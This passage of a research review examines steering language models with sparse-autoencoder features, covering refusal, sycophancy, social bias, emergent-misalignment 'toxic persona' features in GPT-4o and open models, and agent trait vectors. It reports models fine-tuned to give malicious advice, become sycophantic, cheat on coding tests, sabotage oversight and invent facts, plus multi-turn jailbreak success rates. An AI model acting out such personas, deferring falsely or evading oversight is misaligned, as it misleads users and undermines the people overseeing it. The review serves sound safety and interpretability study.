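Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts passed, but their scores set an upper limit. No concept can score below zero, so the share that passed multiplied by their average cannot exceed the average for all concepts:

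share that passed ≤ 0.293 / 0.546 ≈ 54%

The strictest filter must therefore have dropped at least 46% of the concepts at layer 20 and at least 18% at layer 31. The true losses are probably larger, since these minimums assume that every dropped concept scored zero. In the random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of the features, and 0.1 is stricter. The score at layer 20 also drops as the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.01, before it jumps, as one would expect if few concepts were left and the averages had become noisy.

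The filter helps a user identify in advance which features are likely to work, but it doesn't make any concept easier to steer. If the user steers the concepts it filters out with their original features anyway, the average returns to exactly 0.293. If the user gives up on those concepts and counts them as zero, the average is at most 0.293. The filter could make a concept easier to steer if it were used to choose among several candidate features for that concept, but this experiment did not test that.

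*From Input to Output* (2026) shows the trade-off by plotting the average score against coverage, the share of concepts that a filter keeps. It compares the output score with a new filter, in which a language model reads descriptions of what activates a feature and what steering with it does. Both filters rank the same 500 pairs of concepts and features, using the same steered texts from the smaller Gemma model at layer 20. The area under the curve for the new filter was 30.5% larger than for the output score and 23.2% larger than with no filter.

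Together, these percentages imply that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter (1.232 / 1.305 ≈ 0.94). This is consistent with the gains on the larger model, because the area includes every level of coverage and can hide a benefit that appears only when the filter keeps very few concepts. But the result suggests that the output score is a poor general way to rank labelled features by whether they can steer this model.

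### Starting from what people write about

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen responded to AxBench by replacing the automatic labels, which are often long and vague. They took theirs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For example, someone asking about baseball might add the tags "baseball" and "mlb" (Major League Baseball). The study used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

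Their procedure treats every SAE feature as a possible detector for every tag. It calculates the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active and predicts the tag if this share exceeds a threshold. It then scores the predictions with

F = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

where TP counts posts that the feature correctly detects, FP counts false alarms and FN counts missed posts. The weight c adjusts for how common the tag is. With the setting that Jørgensen and Hansen chose, a false alarm for a tag on 2% of posts counts about 20 times as much as a missed post. This favours features that are active almost only when a post dwells on the subject, even if they miss many shorter mentions. They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs of features and tags in each forum.

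They steered the larger Gemma model by clamping each feature, and tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions per pair. They chose the strength separately for each feature. AxBench also chose it separately for each concept, although they say AxBench used one strength for all features and describe their own method as a departure from it. Tuning per feature therefore can't by itself explain why their results were better, though they did have more instructions to choose the strength with, 15 in each round of cross-validation instead of five.

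They were much better. In several forums, the average score was about level with AxBench's score for LoRA, though still below prompting. Steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so the gap came mostly from fluency and following the instruction. A well-chosen feature can bring in a topic about as reliably as a prompt can, but it makes the rest of the answer worse than a prompt does.

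This reply holds up better than the first in one respect, because Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their original automatic labels, and the scores largely agreed with AxBench. A more generous judge or a different way of averaging is therefore unlikely to explain their gains. They also tuned their procedure on only one of the two layers and seven of the eleven forums they reported on, so some of their results come from data they had not used for tuning.

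But the concepts again differ, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's 500 concepts and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting is the only alternative the study tested on the same tags. Its scores rose too, possibly because a tag like "baseball" gives the model a clearer instruction than an automatic label does, and LoRA might well have improved for the same reason. The study shows that SAE features can steer towards some concepts about as well as LoRA steers towards others, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

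Better labels are only part of the explanation. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the original labels, the features their procedure had picked still steered better than random ones, even without the output score. This is surprising because AxBench had also tried choosing features by how well they detect a concept and had gained nothing. But AxBench fixed the concept and looked for the best feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched all tags and features for the 50 pairs that fit best. Their procedure can therefore avoid any concept that the SAE represents badly.

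Jørgensen and Hansen also did not manage to steer the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B well with this method, using SAEs from the same public collection that Ronge and colleagues used. The coffee feature shows that some features from that collection do work on the base model, but a procedure that finds good features in Gemma may not find them in other models.

### When a concept has no usable feature

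Someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept, but both replies start with features that work and report on the concepts those features correspond to. AxBench gives SAEs a similar advantage, because it takes its concepts from feature labels and so never tests a concept that the SAE lacks.

Such gaps are common even in very large SAEs. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often the concept appeared in the training text. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion working features. Their largest had about 12 million, and the SAEs in the two replies to AxBench had about 16,000 and 131,000.

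Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that their minimum of 50 posts per tag helped because popular subjects are more likely to have a feature. Their results are therefore most informative about subjects like baseball, and much less so about a small town, a rare disease or a company's new product.

The model still represents the boroughs that have no feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues point out that several broader features can together specify a narrower concept. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would specify New York City. Steering with such a combination requires setting several strengths at once, and each feature also brings in the other things it stands for. For a rare concept, it is easier to set up a prompt, which only needs the concept's name, or difference of means, which only needs some examples.

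### Is writing about baseball a behaviour?

Concept steering is a broader test than changing a verb. The same feature has to work on several unrelated instructions, and the text has to stay fluent, for up to 128 tokens in the experiment by Arad and colleagues. If a feature does well, its effect lasts beyond the next token and does not depend on one prompt.

However, AxBench measures whether a model writes about a given subject. It rewards the concept in every response, which suits an intervention that always pushes in one direction. Most dispositions that people care about depend on the situation. A model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and it should disagree with users when they are wrong. If a feature made a model refuse as consistently as the bridge feature made it mention bridges, the model would be useless.

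Topics also have their own vocabulary. The output score works for "hair" because a few tokens are enough to show that the model is writing about hair. But a model can defer to a user's mistaken opinion in almost any words, including those it would use to agree with a correct one. A filter based on the tokens a feature most promotes may therefore miss the features most relevant to a disposition like this.

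The steered texts that Jørgensen and Hansen publish show that a feature can change what a model writes about without changing how it behaves. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then, with its usual caution, advised the user to drink responsibly. With a feature for dinosaurs, it suggested names like "Dino Academy" for a video channel about applying to graduate school. These names would be of little use to the person who asked, but the judge gave the answer full marks for following the instruction and 1.5 overall.

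The judge can also be too strict. With a feature for Spain, the model wrote a comment in Spanish inside a block of code and received a concept rating of 0. With a feature for training, it filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and again received 0. In a small trial, Danish students tended to be more generous than the model judge on some ratings. AxBench may therefore miss real but indirect effects, and a change in behaviour is likely to be indirect.

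Steering could have made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge in the same way it put the bridge into a love story, without any wider change in how the model represented its role. The claim looks more like a change in behaviour because the model was describing itself. But it was answering a question about what it looks like, which calls for the name of an object, and steering had made the bridge far more likely than any other object.

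For similar reasons, a low score on AxBench is weak evidence that a feature cannot affect behaviour. Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature made a Gemma model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names. A judge looking for text about "unknown entities" might have given those refusals a low concept rating, and would probably also have marked them down for not answering.

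## Can features control refusal, sycophancy and social bias?

Refusing and agreeing are right only in some situations, so a test of steering either one has to include cases where the model's behaviour should not change. For example, a model steered to refuse harmful requests should still answer a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

### Strengthening refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They first gave it one prompt, a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused. Of the SAE's 24,576 features, 52 were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each of these to 12 in turn while the model responded to 250 prompts from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless requests. Without relying on feature labels, they chose the feature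 that most increased refusals of the harmful prompts.

The table shows the results on the full test. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the system prompt is a standing instruction to behave responsibly.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| System prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |
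| Chosen feature at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Chosen feature at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Runner-up feature at 12 | 79% | 19% | 58% | 77% |
| Chosen feature at 12, only on prompts flagged as unsafe | 86% | 9% | 66% | 85% |

The feature generalised well from one refusal to many kinds of harm, but its side effects were large and grew quickly with steering strength. Raising the strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful requests by 5 points and of harmless requests by 28 points, and it halved the mathematics score.

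Refusals did not cause the lower exam scores, since O'Brien and colleagues found none among the exam answers. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Imperfect reconstruction by the SAE doesn't explain the loss either. Their main experiments added the reconstruction error back (which is optional in their general description of the method), and inserting the SAE without steering lowered the MMLU score by only about 2 points. The problem is also not specific to refusal. Amplifying a feature for philosophy could do even more damage than amplifying the refusal feature, and it led the model to credit the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

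Some of the side effects come from how the feature was chosen. In the search on 250 prompts, the top-ranked feature made the model refuse 97% of harmful requests and 65% of harmless ones. The second-ranked feature separated the two much better, with refusal rates of 84% and 18%. A search that scored refusals of both harmful and harmless requests would have picked the second feature, which also reduced maths performance far less, although it still lowered the model's MMLU score by 11 points.

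The benefit extended to longer conversations. In one test, another model spent up to ten turns leading Phi-3 Mini from innocent questions towards a harmful request. These attempts succeeded 56% of the time without steering, 43% with the feature at 10 and 33% with it at 12. The system prompt did slightly better, at 29%, and barely affected the exam scores. But it made the model refuse 55% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, compared with 46% for the feature at 12 and 22% for the unsteered model.

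Weaker steering sometimes gave a much better trade-off. Clamping two refusal features to 4 reduced the success of one automated attack from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K did not fall at all. Results for Llama 3.1 8B show how narrow the useful range can be:

| Strength of the Llama feature | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
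| No steering | 60% | 3% | 68% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 7% | 66% | 81% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 12% | 59% | 61% |
| 3 | 82% | 16% | 53% | 7% |

A steering strength of 1.5 gives a worthwhile increase in refusals of harmful requests with little loss of capability. At 3, the model refuses only slightly more harmful requests than at 2.5 but can hardly do mathematics. Someone who tuned the strength on refusals alone would miss this loss.

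The simplest way to avoid most of the damage is to steer only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as unsafe, which restores nearly all of the lost ability (last row of the Phi-3 table). But the classifier then selects which prompts to refuse, and the feature only carries out the refusal. A developer with a good classifier could instead return a fixed refusal without steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the feature for borderline prompts, where the classifier's output is uncertain. They also used the same model to flag prompts and to judge whether responses were refusals, so the two measurements may share errors.

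### Would a simpler vector do as well?

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared SAE features with a difference-of-means vector, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do. Using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, they strengthened refusal either by adding the vector or by amplifying the SAE features most similar to it. They compared the two methods at equal sizes of change, relative to the length of the residual stream vector. Without steering, the model complied with 91% of the harmful requests and scored 70% on GSM8K.

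| Relative size of the change | Harmful requests answered: vector | Harmful requests answered: SAE features | GSM8K: vector | GSM8K: SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36% | 17% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 29% | 12% | 68% | 40% |
| 0.42 | 18% | 5% | 68% | 14% |
| 0.47 | 14% | 0.4% | 68% | 4% |

At any given size, the SAE features suppress harmful answers more than the vector does, but they also damage mathematical performance far more. It is fairer to compare settings that are about equally safe. The features bring harmful answers down to 17% at a size of 0.24, with a GSM8K score of 51%. The vector brings them down to 18% at a size of 0.42, with a score of 68%. The vector therefore gives almost the same protection with a small fraction of the loss in mathematics, even though it changes the activations more. The text stayed coherent with both methods, so a fluency check would not have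 revealed the difference.

This is strong evidence against using SAE features in this way, but Luo and colleagues tested strengthening refusal on only one model. The comparison also leaves out harmless requests, so the vector could have caused many unnecessary refusals.

Using features more selectively might work better. *REINS* (2026) argues that adding a refusal signal is not enough, because the features that support a harmful answer can differ from those that support a refusal. It suppresses the harmful-answer features, which it identifies separately for each prompt, and adds the refusal features only at a fixed number of early positions. It also screens out refusal features that are active in ordinary assistant phrases or in unsafe answers. O'Brien and colleagues did not screen features this way, and they kept their chosen feature on throughout every response.

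### Splitting steering vectors into features

SAEs can also help researchers understand a steering vector that already works. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) computes the difference-of-means vector from pairs of examples, so the vector also includes any other consistent difference within the pairs besides the behaviour. Splitting the vector into SAE features could reveal these unwanted parts, much as Conmy and Nanda found features for blank spaces in their wedding vector.

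In 2024, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, used an algorithm to approximate steering vectors for Phi-3 Mini with a few SAE features. For refusal, two features, one active on warnings about obscene content and one on apologies, together had at least as strong an effect as the original vector, without lowering the model's MMLU score. The researchers questioned how robust this result was. They had used about 100 samples and one safety judge, and the result got worse with more or fewer features.

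Sycophancy was much harder to control. The steering vector came from multiple-choice questions, by comparing answers that agreed with the user's opinion with answers that did not. Adding it made the model endorse a diet of candy at every meal, and a slightly higher strength produced gibberish. The vector was then rebuilt from three features, none of which clearly represented deferring to the user. One was active on answers that were sometimes wrong, one seemed to track repeated phrases, and one responded to the multiple-choice format.

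When the researchers steered with this rebuilt vector, one response began by agreeing with the user but then explained that candy at every meal was a bad idea. A test that checked only for "yes" would count this as sycophancy, although the model gave the right advice. In two generations of Gemma models, the researchers did not find a small set of features that reproduced the original effect.

The difference between the two behaviours makes sense because refusals tend to use similar words, such as apologies, so a few features can cover much of what they have in common. The same is not true of deference. A vector built from multiple-choice answers may also contain as much information about the format as about the user.

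Refusal also varies somewhat across categories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs to separate features shared by several refusal categories from those specific to one. A feature found in a single refusal could belong to either group, so it needs testing on other categories, as O'Brien and colleagues did. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses SAE features to clean steering vectors for sycophancy and four other behaviours. A language model classifies the features as relevant or irrelevant based on their descriptions.

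### A feature for talking to someone

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) approached sycophancy indirectly in *No Matter Who You Are*, looking for features related to "addressivity", the quality of being directed at a listener. They hypothesised that chat training teaches a model to address someone and to please that person at the same time, so the two become linked.

To find one such feature, they gave the model the same texts with two kinds of instruction, either to reply to a user or to continue the text. They averaged each feature's activation over the model's output, then picked the feature whose average was most elevated in conversation and the one whose average was most elevated when the model continued a text. They found similar pairs by changing the chat format and by changing whether an opinion belonged to the user or to a third person.

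Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were steered by adding a feature's decoder direction at every token, with the strength limited so that MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 5%. The table shows the results for the features found with the two instructions. The second measure uses posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly.

| Model and measure | With text-continuation feature | Unsteered | With conversation feature |
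|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: gives up a correct answer when challenged | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| Gemma: score for validating the user | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Gemma: turns of debate before changing its position | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama: gives up a correct answer when challenged | 67% | 72% | 75% |
| Llama: score for validating the user | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Llama: turns of debate before changing its position | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

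This is some of the best evidence that features can affect a broad behaviour. The effects go in the expected direction for factual questions, personal advice and debates, although the features came from none of these tasks. Across all features and measures, 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma and 54 of 60 for Llama were statistically significant in the expected direction. Two of the Llama features turned out to be the same, so some of the Llama comparisons are duplicates. Random features at the same strength had no such effect.

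The size of the improvement is less impressive, since even with the text-continuation feature, the models abandoned a correct answer in about 70% of cases when a user merely expressed doubt. The largest reductions were in measures of tone and framing, which are harder to rate reliably than a changed answer. The factual test also started only from correct answers, so it can't show whether a model that defers less has simply become more stubborn and would also reject a valid correction.

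Sun and colleagues found almost no consistent effect in the base versions of the same models. Removing the features' directions usually made the base models worse at identifying who was speaking to whom, so the directions already had a role before chat training. Their link to sycophancy seems to have come from that training. The unknown-entity feature, by contrast, already affected how base models processed names, and its effect carried over to the chat versions. A test on a base model can therefore miss what a feature will do after further training.

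An additional experiment used the same feature in the base and chat versions and required a one-word answer. Its two measures sometimes disagreed:

| Model and question | Change in logit difference towards the sycophantic answer | Change in share of sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama chat model, factual questions | +1.80 | +0.4 points |
| Llama base model, judging the user's conduct | +0.10 | +19.8 points |

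Judging by the logit difference, the feature seems to matter mainly in the chat model, but a fifth of the base model's answers to this question also changed. The base model had presumably been almost undecided, so a very small effect was enough to change them.

### Social bias in Claude

Five months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) tested the same SAE on social bias. It covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for gender stereotypes, ageism, political ideologies and neutrality, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, scores on MMLU and a set of medical questions stayed largely intact for all 29 features, but they dropped sharply outside that range. It is encouraging that one safe range suited every feature, since the useful strengths in Llama had varied widely.

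Within this range, they measured bias with BBQ, a question-answering test for stereotypes about nine kinds of social group. Some features did roughly what their labels suggested. Setting a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, with larger reductions for age (17%) and disability (7%), without lowering accuracy. A feature for neutrality also reduced bias for all nine groups but slightly lowered accuracy. It may have made the model less likely to give a definite answer even when the question contained one.

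Other labels were misleading. Increasing the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* that may help to explain the rise in gender bias. They asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, its suggestions used both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it used only "she" and added that nursing has historically been a mostly female profession. At 12, it wrote about schoolteachers instead. Steering with the feature did bring up the subject of gender bias, as the label suggests, but it did not make the model less biased.

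The same problem appeared with political questions. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs raised the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points. A feature for political neutrality moved anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets this as neutrality, but random choice between two options would also give 50%.

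Prompts also shifted answers on both abortion and immigration, so the spillover between the two is not necessarily a fault of the SAE. When the researchers told Claude that it generally supported abortion rights, it gave anti-abortion answers 13% of the time and anti-immigration answers 16% of the time. When they told it that it generally opposed abortion, these rates rose to 83% and 51%. The shift on immigration was half as large as the shift on abortion, compared with a little over two fifths for the feature. The model may have learned that these opinions tend to go together. The effects of prompts were also not always predictable, since telling Claude that it strongly opposed abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than telling it that it generally did.

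All the bias and political scores come from multiple-choice questions. They show that features can shift which answer Claude selects, but the effect on a job reference or career advice written by Claude could be quite different.

### Removing gender from a classifier

The clearest success against bias involved a classifier rather than a chat model. Marks and colleagues, whose circuit-tracing method was also used in the grammar experiments, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either profession or gender.

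They used their circuit method to find the SAE features that most influenced the classifier, which read the activations of either Pythia-70m or Gemma 2 2B. A person then inspected these features and marked the ones irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote words associated with women. The researchers set the marked features to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data. They call this technique SHIFT. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

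| Classifier | Accuracy: Pythia | Accuracy in worst group: Pythia | Accuracy: Gemma | Accuracy in worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 24% | 68% | 18% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 89% | 76% | 76% | 50% |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93% | 89% | 95% | 93% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 92% | 95% | 93% |

This counts as generalisation because the corrected classifier worked on male nurses and female professors, groups that were absent from its training data. It matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random features had essentially no effect, so the improvement depended on which features were removed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on three language models with a faster method for finding features, and reached similar accuracy with fewer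 of them.

However, the task may be too easy to show that SAEs are needed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* found that removing only ten features from Pythia's embeddings, which represent individual tokens, gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55 marked features. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training worked even better, giving 93.7% accuracy with a classifier that read an earlier layer. A commenter, apparently one of the original researchers, accepted the criticism and added that SHIFT can reveal a misleading pattern nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing the pattern in advance.

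A classifier is also an easier case than a chat model for reasons unrelated to the dataset. It gives one of two answers, so the edit cannot cause repetitive or off-topic text. Gender is irrelevant to all its decisions, so the edit can apply to every input. A chat model should ignore gender when recommending a career, but must still use it to choose the right pronoun for a person. The researchers could also retrain the classifier to recover from the damage. In Gemma, removing the features alone brought accuracy to only 76%, and retraining added the other 19 points. Feature steering in a chat model normally omits retraining, because avoiding it is one of the method's main attractions.

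## Can features control a model's persona or how an agent acts?

A persona is a consistent character that a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant or a film villain, and it can affect answers on any subject. An agent's behaviour is broad in a different way, because each action changes the situation the model faces next. Reliably controlling either with a feature would be much stronger evidence of transfer than making a model write about baseball.

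A feature influences a behaviour if changing it makes the behaviour more or less common than an equally large change in an unrelated direction does. Reliable control also requires that a steering strength chosen in advance produces roughly the intended amount of the behaviour on new prompts, without changing much else.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

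To look for the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version. They then ran the chat model on 44 prompts that might elicit malicious answers, before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and calculated for each feature

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and added each one's decoder direction at every token of the original GPT-4o. For the 40 features that caused the most misaligned answers, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest one at which a model judge rated no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The final list contained the ten features with the strongest effects.

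The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chat model to play a character without rules. Steering with it made GPT-4o write like a comically evil villain. When offered one wish, the model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature's direction from the fine-tuned models made them give misaligned answers less often. Several of the other nine features represent kinds of sarcasm.

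Evidence besides steering also suggests that this feature matters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o also made the bad advice in the training data more probable. Fine-tuning could therefore fit that data better by activating the feature, which would also affect unrelated answers. This explanation is more complete than the one researchers have for the unknown-entity feature, which had almost no effect at natural values. However, Wang and colleagues steered as strongly as they could while keeping the model coherent, so their steering results don't show how much of the misalignment the feature's natural increase causes.

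They also found that no single feature covers all misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a feature for satire did cause factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in a pattern that matched any one feature. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests. Its misalignment score on the main test was 0%, but it became more deceptive in other ways. In the original GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased two of these deceptive behaviours, sabotaging oversight and inventing facts about recent events. It did not increase the third, confidently answering questions that required tools the model didn't have.

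The limit on incoherent answers rules out settings that mostly produce gibberish, but it would not detect a loss of ability, such as the collapse in mathematics that Luo and colleagues found. Further fine-tuning is also a strong alternative to steering here. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked almost as well.

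### Restoring the assistant

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation fell most after the harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the largest drop is most active on the token that marks the start of an assistant's reply. Steering with this "assistant persona" feature brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. The researchers had fixed the steering strength in advance at 0.4 times the typical length of the residual stream vector. This is closer to reliable control than anything in the original paper, although the models all had a similar fault and were tested on a small set of open-ended questions.

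Many of the features that best restored good behaviour had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when OpenAI subtracted them. Subtracting a feature that can correct misalignment therefore does not necessarily cause misalignment.

Ranking features by how much their activation changes can also miss important ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead ranked features with a slope-based estimate of their effects, similar to the one in the grammar experiments. They estimated how much each feature's direction in the prompt raised the probability of a misaligned answer, then subtracted the estimate for an acceptable answer to the same prompt. The 100 features that ranked highest on this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 whose activation changed most.

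They repeated the analysis on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and the same feature ranked first in both cases. The feature is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It clearly influences both behaviours, so using it to make a model less sycophantic would probably also change how aggressive the model is.

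### Replications in open models

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) found similar features in small Llama and Qwen models, including ones for villains and gaslighting. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues followed with a larger replication in August 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security data, and trained matching models on harmless data from the same fields. They listed the features that differed most between the harmful and harmless versions, then used the features' labels to choose about 30 per model for steering.

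The table shows the share of misaligned answers. For steering, it gives the best result with no more than 10% incoherent answers.

| Model | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Misaligned answers with best feature | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
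| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

The basic finding therefore holds in three model families, and in both Gemma models a single feature had a larger effect than the harmful training. The best Gemma 3 feature made the model call itself a "harmful assistant" and propose cruel plans, although the model sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical.

However, only 25 of the 126 chosen features worked, and a larger change in activation did not mean a larger steering effect. The labels did help, since features picked at random from the same lists produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen ones. This comparison covers the three smaller models but not Gemma 3, which had the most striking result.

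A feature's ability to cause misalignment also didn't predict its ability to remove it. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature reduced misaligned answers to about 1% in all three fields, but the features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to correct it across fields. Strengthening features that the harmful training had suppressed often worked. Strengthening one of them reduced Llama's rate of misaligned answers after medical training from 23% to 2%. The models with security training were harder to correct. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a feature corrects a model best when it matches the mechanism behind that model's misalignment. If so, someone would have to find the right feature again for each new fault.

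They also acknowledge a 2026 critique by Gupta and colleagues, who argue that the usual test of emergent misalignment is unrealistic and sensitive to details of its design. In this test, a model answers eight open-ended questions, and a model judge scores the answers for alignment and coherence, with fixed cut-offs for each. In another study with the same judge, two human annotators each agreed with it on whether an answer was misaligned more than 90% of the time. This supports the individual ratings but not the choice of questions, which can greatly affect the results. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

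Other work suggests that an SAE isn't necessary for this kind of steering. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activation gave a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Removing them throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced the resulting misalignment from 28% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task.

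Nadaf worked with one model and did not compare these directions with SAE features, so it is unclear which steer better. SAEs may be more useful for discovering what to steer. To build the two system prompts, Nadaf had to suspect in advance that recklessness was involved. Wang and colleagues had to know that their model misbehaved, but not that villains and sarcasm were involved. They say the SAE helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did.

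### Five vectors for an agent

Yap's study of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, published in March 2026, took features from conversation to tool use. It covered five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. For each one, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring out a high or low level of the trait, and trained a linear probe to tell them apart from the SAE's feature activations. The probe gives each feature i a weight wᵢ, and passing these weights through the SAE's decoder produces the steering vector:

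v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Steering with the vector v avoids a threshold that limits steering inside the SAE. Yap's SAEs keep only the most active features at each token (64 to 128, depending on the layer), so strengthening a feature outside that group has no effect.

Yap ran the agent 1,800 times, on 50 scenarios under one unsteered and 35 steered conditions. The autonomy vector had the clearest effect. At strength 2, it increased the number of tool calls other than questions to the user by d = 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43). Questions to the user fell from 78% of all tool calls to 5%, while running code rose from 0% to 48%.

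The table shows how each vector affected four measures at strength 2, again as d.

| Vector | Asking the user at least once | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | −0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | −1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | −1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
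| Deference | −0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the agent less likely to ask the user, and Yap concluded that they mainly affect one tendency, to act rather than ask. The evidence for this is good for three of the vectors, which also led the agent to make more of the other tool calls. With the persistence and risk vectors, the increase in other calls was not statistically significant, so part of their very large effect on asking may come from the agent being inactive, as with the autonomy vector at strength 5.

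The vectors' names are a poor guide to their effects. The persistence vector reduced the number of turns, which was Yap's measure of persistence, and the deference vector made the agent consult the user less. The deference vector and the measure of deference concern different things, because Yap's prompts defined deference partly as following instructions literally and not challenging the user. An agent that does this may well ask fewer questions.

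The vectors do differ in which tools they favour. With the tool-use vector at strength 3, web searches made up 88% of all calls. The average number of calls other than questions rose from 0.30 to 4.00 per run, but d was only 0.39, so the spread between runs must have been very large. A few runs probably account for much of the increase. At strength 2, the same vector left the agent without any tool calls in 58% of runs, more than without steering, so its effect doesn't grow smoothly with strength.

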